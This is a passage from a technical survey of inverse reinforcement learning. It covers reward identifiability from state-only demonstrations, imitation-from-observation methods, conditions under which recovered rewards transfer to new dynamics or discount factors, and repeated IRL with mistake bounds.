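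For a visited state s, dividing τ(s,s') by σ(s) gives the distribution of the next state, Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a). This is a mixture of the transition rows P(·|s,a), one row for each action, and the weights are the action probabilities that we want. Suppose two policies give the same mixture, and let c(a) be the difference between their probabilities for action a. Then

Σ_a c(a) P(s'|s,a) = 0 for every s'.

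If the transition rows in s are linearly independent, every c(a) must be zero, so the policies agree in s. If this holds in every visited state, the state pairs determine d_E, and the results for fully recorded experts apply. Linear independence requires at least as many possible next states as actions.

If the rows are dependent, some nonzero c solves the equation. Each row sums to 1, so the entries of c sum to zero, and we can add a small multiple of c to any policy that uses all the actions in s without changing what an observer sees. For example, give the agent in A a third action, "drift", which leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. Its row is the average of the rows for staying and switching. An agent that leaves A on half of its visits may always be drifting, which means drifting is at least as good as the other actions. Or it may be mixing staying and switching, which must then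 be equally good. Some policies can still be identified when the rows are dependent, since an agent that leaves A on every visit must always be switching.

Linear independence has a second consequence. It allows us to write any state-action reward as the expected value of a reward on state pairs, by solving

Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) R(s,s') = r(s,a) for every a.

The return is then R·τ, and the argument for state rewards carries over with τ in place of σ.

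When transitions are random, the pairs of successive states show how often the expert takes each action but not which action it took at a given step. The estimated frequencies are imprecise if the actions' transition rows are nearly dependent. If one action leaves a state with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.55, an error of 0.01 in the observed frequency of leaving shifts the estimated action probability by 0.1. An unused action can then appear to be used, which implies a tie between actions that the expert's reward doesn't have. If each action leads with certainty to a different next state, every pair identifies the action.

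### Imitation from observation

Researchers in robotics and machine learning use the same quantities to copy an expert from recordings that omit the expert's actions. They mostly want a policy, and many of them infer the reward only as a way to get one.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) defines the state-pair occupancy. It proves that learning a cost on state pairs and then planning under that cost gives the same state-pair occupancy as directly minimising a measure of the difference from the expert's. *f-IRL* (2020) matches state occupancies instead and produces a stationary reward, one that stays fixed after training. Its input can be expert recordings or a distribution over states that the designer wants. On simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmarks, it needed fewer expert trajectories and less interaction with the environment than earlier methods.

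Matching state occupancies doesn't guarantee imitation. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out that different policies can visit the same states equally often, as the two policies at (1/2, 1/2) do. It also notes that there may be no policy that produces the target distribution. For example, a designer might ask for (1, 0) in the two-state MDP, where the closest any policy can come is (3/4, 1/4).

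LobsDICE matches state pairs, for cases where the learner can't experiment. The learner has state-only recordings of an expert and recordings with actions from other agents of unknown quality. Kim, Lee and colleagues minimise

KL(τ ‖ τ_E) + α KL(d ‖ d_I)

over d and τ, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and d_I is the occupancy measure of the other agents. The constraints are the flow constraints and the equation that defines τ from d, so this is a convex problem over the occupancy polytope. The α term keeps the learner close to actions that the data cover. If several action distributions produce the expert's state pairs, it also picks the one closest to what the other agents did, which is no evidence about what the expert did.

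Kim, Lee and colleagues tested LobsDICE on a range of tasks of this kind, without further interaction with the environment. It recovered the expert's state visits and outperformed strong alternatives. One rival approach infers each missing action from the states before and after it, then imitates the inferred actions. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that this can be suboptimal unless the dynamics are deterministic and each action leads to a different next state, so that the two states identify the action.

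*Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) solves the corresponding problem for state occupancies through its dual, which has a value for each state. In one version, the solution multiplies the recorded occupancy of each state-action pair by

max(0, 1 + advantage(s,a)).

The penalty for deviating from the data relaxes complementary slackness, so the learner still uses slightly worse actions and drops one only when its advantage falls to −1. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) explains that methods in this family first estimate the learner's occupancy and then train a policy to reproduce it.

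*IOSTOM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2025) leaves actions out of the training objective. The method first learns how the agent should move from state to state, then infers actions that would produce these moves. In tests with expert state trajectories and separate recordings of suboptimal actions, it substantially outperformed earlier methods and needed less data.

The rewards that these methods compute may be poor evidence of what the expert wants. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), the recovered reward for a state pair is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's occupancy of that pair and the learner's. Training stops changing the policy once the two occupancies match, but the ratio is then 1 and the reward is zero for every pair that occurs. The method can therefore copy the expert perfectly and end with a reward that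 would fit any behaviour. LobsDICE uses a similar ratio, with the learner replaced by the other agents who supplied the additional recordings. Its reward doesn't vanish, but it would change if different agents had supplied them.

All of this assumes that the learner can do what the expert did. Suppose a robot in the two-state MDP cannot leave A. Half of its runs start there, so it spends at least half of its discounted time in A and cannot match an expert with state occupancy (1/4, 3/4). *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) addresses this problem by using the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions it can perform, and giving the others less influence on what the robot learns.

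## Several environments and transfer to new dynamics

A common argument for inferring a reward rather than a policy is that copying the expert doesn't help a robot that can't do what the expert did, but the robot could still use the expert's reward to choose other actions. This works only if the recovered reward keeps its meaning when the dynamics change, which belonging to the feasible reward set doesn't guarantee. The shaping vectors M^T η depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so each environment has its own normal cone.

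### A shaped reward after a change in dynamics

In the running example, all policies are equally good under the shaping vector for B, (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1). If "switch" in A stops working and leaves the agent in A, choosing it still gives a reward of −1/2, but the agent no longer reaches B, where later rewards would have made up for the loss. Staying in A is then strictly better under the shaping vector, while the two actions remain equally good under the zero reward.

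A change in discount factor can have a larger effect. Adding three times the shaping vector for A to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (1.5, 3, 1, −1.5), and with γ = 1/2 the two rewards rank all policies identically. With γ = 0.9, the expert's policy of switching in A and staying in B is still optimal under (0, 0, 1, 0), but under the shaped reward the best policy is to stay in A and switch in B. An agent in A then gets 15 by staying forever and 12 by moving to B and staying there. An agent in B gets 12 by moving to A and staying there, and 10 by staying in B forever.

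### What exact transfer requires

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that IRL generalises to a set of transition laws and constraint limits if all the rewards it could return lead to the same optimal occupancy measure under each of them. Their theorem considers all transition laws in a neighbourhood of the original one, however small, together with all possible limits. IRL generalises to these if and only if every reward it could return equals the expert's own reward plus a constant. The theorem assumes that:

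- the expert is optimal for some reward in the class the analyst considers;
- some policy uses every state-action pair and stays strictly within the limits;
- the regulariser is strictly convex, so each reward has only one optimal occupancy measure;
- the regulariser is steep, so the expert uses every action.

One direction is immediate, since adding a constant never changes the best policy. The other direction uses limits so loose that they don't matter. Two rewards then lead to the same behaviour under a transition law only if they differ by a shaping vector for that law. For transfer to the whole neighbourhood, their difference must be a shaping vector for every law in it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct two laws whose shaping spaces share only the constants, then mix a little of each into a law near the original. The mixtures' shaping spaces also share only the constants unless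 a certain determinant is zero. This determinant is a polynomial in the mixing weight and isn't zero everywhere, so it has finitely many roots, and arbitrarily small weights avoid them.

If the analyst allows every possible reward, one expert is never enough in an MDP with more than one state, because the shaping space has |S| dimensions and the space of constant rewards has only one. Without a regulariser, IRL usually doesn't meet this definition even in the original MDP, because the zero reward is always feasible.

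### Restricting the reward to features

The analyst can remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = Φw. Let the columns of Ψ be the costs that the constraints limit. Under the same assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that IRL recovers the expert's reward exactly if

rank [Φ, M^T, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank [M^T, Ψ].

This means that no nonzero combination of features is also a combination of shaping vectors and constraint costs. In the two-state MDP without constraints, the single feature (0, 0, 1, 1), which indicates being in B, passes this test. Adding a feature for being in A makes the test fail because the two features sum to a constant, but this failure is harmless for transfer.

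The experiment used a grid of 36 cells, where the agent moves as intended 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in a random neighbouring cell. The entropy-regularised expert received a reward of 0.5 in two cells and could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. One reward class had a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, which passes the rank test, and the other had a feature for every cell, which fails. The table shows how much the learned policy lost under the expert's objective, first with the time limits and then without them.

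| Features | Method takes the limits into account | Loss with limits | Loss without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 boundary cells | Yes | 5 × 10^−15 | 9 × 10^−14 |
| All 36 cells | Yes | 2 × 10^−10 | 0.0017 |
| 20 boundary cells | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All 36 cells | No | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Ignoring the limits did far more harm than using too many features. With all 36 features, the class contains the constraint costs, so the method can't determine how attractive the restricted areas are to an expert who has reached the limit. The experiment used the expert's exact occupancy measure and changed only the limits, so it doesn't test transfer to new dynamics.

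### Watching the expert in two environments

The analyst can observe experts with the same reward r in several environments instead of restricting the reward. This is still one inverse linear program. Each environment k has its own value vector v_k, which must satisfy M_k^T v_k ≥ r, with equality on the state-action pairs that its expert uses. The feasible set of rewards is the intersection of the cones for the individual environments.

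For entropy-regularised experts, each environment determines the reward up to its own shaping vectors, so two environments together leave only the vectors that are shaping in both. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments share only constants, then either no reward fits both experts or the reward is unique up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that is easy to compute:

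rank [M_1^T, M_2^T] = 2|S| − 1.

Each matrix has rank |S|, so the intersection of the shaping spaces has dimension 2|S| minus the rank of the combined matrix. Constant rewards always account for one dimension, and the test checks that there are no others.

The two-state MDP and the version with the broken switch pass this test. The earlier expert, with an entropy weight of 1, switches in A and stays in B with probability 3/4 each, which gave p = 2 log 3 and q = −2 log 3. When the switch is broken, both actions in A have the same consequences, so the log of the ratio of switch to stay frequencies there equals r(A switch) − r(A stay). If the expert now uses both actions equally often, its reward is about (0, 0, 2.2, 2.2) plus a constant, so it values being in B. If it still tries to switch three times as often as it stays, its reward is about (0, 1.1, 1.1, 0) plus a constant, so it values the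 actions themselves.

An analyst who saw only the original environment and assumed that the reward depends only on the state would have given the first answer in both cases. Restricting the reward class therefore gives a transferable reward only if the expert's reward satisfies the restriction.

The two environments can also differ only in their discount factors, as when a patient and an impatient person face the same choices. Rolland and colleagues show that this is enough exactly when the matrices P_a − P_b, stacked for a fixed action a and every other action b, have rank |S| − 1. To see why, suppose a reward is shaping under both discount factors, with potentials η_1 and η_2. Comparing any two actions gives

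(P_a − P_b)(γ_1 η_1 − γ_2 η_2) = 0,

so under the rank condition γ_1 η_1 − γ_2 η_2 is constant. The equality of the two shaping rewards then makes η_1 − η_2 constant too. Since γ_1 and γ_2 differ, both potentials must be constant. The two-state MDP meets the condition.

Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Suppose part of the state is the weather, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Any reward that depends only on the weather is then a shaping reward, because the agent can't influence its total. This is true even if the weather follows different probabilities in each environment. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study when a reward transfers without being fully identified. For entropy-regularised experts, the recovered reward transfers if every reward that is shaping in all the observed environments is also shaping in the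 new one. A reward for good weather is still shaping in the new environment as long as the agent can't influence the weather there.

### Environments that are almost the same

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, if the agent has at least two actions, any two transition laws can be made to pass the rank test by an arbitrarily small change. Passing the test therefore guarantees little when the policies are estimated.

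Suppose that in the second environment "switch" in A fails only 1% of the time. The pair of environments passes. Adding ten times the original shaping vector for B to the reward has no effect in the first environment. In the second, it is equivalent to lowering the reward for "A switch" by 0.05, which is hard to detect in a modest sample. If the switch then breaks completely, the same addition is equivalent to lowering that reward by 5. An agent with an entropy weight of 1 would then try to switch about 150 times less often, relative to staying, than it would under the true reward.

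Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the system of equations for the value functions is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in its inputs cause only small errors in its solution. The follow-up by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes this precise with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first principal angle between two shaping spaces is always zero because both contain the constants. The second, θ, is positive exactly when the environments pass the rank test. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then under any transition law the policy that is optimal for that reward loses at most

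ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward. Here c depends on the regulariser, the reward class and the MDP. The theorem needs a steep regulariser with enough curvature, and every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency.

The formula shows why similar environments are a poor choice, but the guarantee can be extremely weak. For entropy regularization, 1/c includes the factor exp(2R/((1−γ)β)), where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.95 and β = 1, this factor alone is about 2 × 10^17. The follow-up paper notes that these constants are for the worst case and that better ones may exist.

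It also proves that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to nearby dynamics. Apart from the error in fitting the expert, the bound on the loss grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. The bound also grows with the square of the reward class's diameter, so the size of rewards must be limited. Otherwise the recovered reward could include a very large multiple of a shaping vector, and even a small change in dynamics would matter. This result is compatible with the earlier impossibility result, which concerned exact transfer.

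In the paper's experiments, two experts crossed a grid where the wind sometimes pushed them one cell further, north for one expert and east for the other. When the wind was stronger, the two environments differed more, and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

If the analyst can choose the environments, it makes sense to pick those that reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-phase method for this. The learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available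 environments shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, but the bound on the length of the first phase does. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes rewards that are linear in known features and an entropy-regularised expert whose entropy weight is known. If the expert doesn't fit this model, the bound gains a term proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

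### Experts without regularisation

The rank test establishes less for the plain linear program. With an exactly optimal expert and no regulariser, each environment gives a cone of rewards. The test checks only for vectors that we can both add and subtract without limit, so vectors that we can add but not subtract may remain even if the test passes.

Suppose the expert's reward is (0, 0, 1, 0). It switches in A and stays in B under the original dynamics, and after the switch breaks it stays in both states. Together, the two cones require

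r(A stay) ≤ [r(A switch) + r(B stay)]/2

r(B switch) ≤ 1.5 r(B stay) − 0.5 r(A switch)

r(A switch) ≤ r(A stay).

The first two inequalities come from the original environment, and the second environment adds only the third. The intersection is still four-dimensional, although the environments pass the rank test. The old shaping vector (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1) satisfies all three inequalities, though its negative violates the third, so adding any positive multiple of the vector to a feasible reward still gives a feasible reward.

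This remaining freedom can make transfer fail. Under the original dynamics with any discount factor below 1/2, the reward (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1) makes it optimal to stay in A and switch in B, the opposite of what the true reward favours. The penalty on "B switch" can also still be arbitrarily large, and the scale of the reward is still unknown. Restricting the features doesn't remove the problem. If the reward is w × (0, 0, 1, 1), an entropy-regularised expert's behaviour determines w exactly when the entropy weight is known, but the plain linear program gives only w ≥ 0.

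According to the follow-up, guarantees like its own will probably be difficult to obtain without a steep regulariser. Without one, the expert can be optimal or nearly optimal under a reward that is far from the true one, even if we ignore differences due to shaping.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) obtain guarantees without regularisation by giving the learner a sequence of tasks. A person has a fixed, unknown reward θ for each state, and each task adds a known reward R. In driving, θ might represent courtesy to other road users and R the goal of parking the car. The person always acts optimally for θ + R. Two values of θ lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant, so the learner can set θ to zero in one reference state.

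If the learner chooses the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each state, the person can stay or move to the reference state, which has no exit and a reward of zero. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The learner then adjusts R(s) to halve the remaining range for θ(s). It does this for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states. If θ lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine every entry of θ to within 0.001. The known task rewards fix the scale of θ, much as known incentives do in policy teaching. Without them, the scale would stay unknown even if the learner could choose any number of environments.

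If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner proposes a policy for each one. The person provides a demonstration only if the policy's normalised return is more than ε below the best possible, which counts as a mistake. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible values for θ and plans as if the centre c were correct. Let σ* and σ be the state occupancies of the person's policy and the learner's. After a mistake,

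(θ + R)·(σ* − σ) > ε and (c + R)·(σ* − σ) ≤ 0.

Subtracting gives (θ − c)·(σ* − σ) > ε. The task reward cancels, and the true θ must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around what remains. With d = |S| − 1 unknown rewards, Amin and colleagues show that the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε),

however many tasks there are and however they vary. For 20 states and ε = 0.1, this is 3,922. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method must make a number of mistakes that grows at least like d log(1/ε). The argument uses only the linearity of returns, so it also covers state-action rewards, with d = |S||A|.

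The bound limits the number of mistakes but not the error in the estimate of θ. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, even if its estimate of θ remains far from the truth. That error may then cause a mistake on a new task, but the resulting demonstration shrinks the set of possible rewards.
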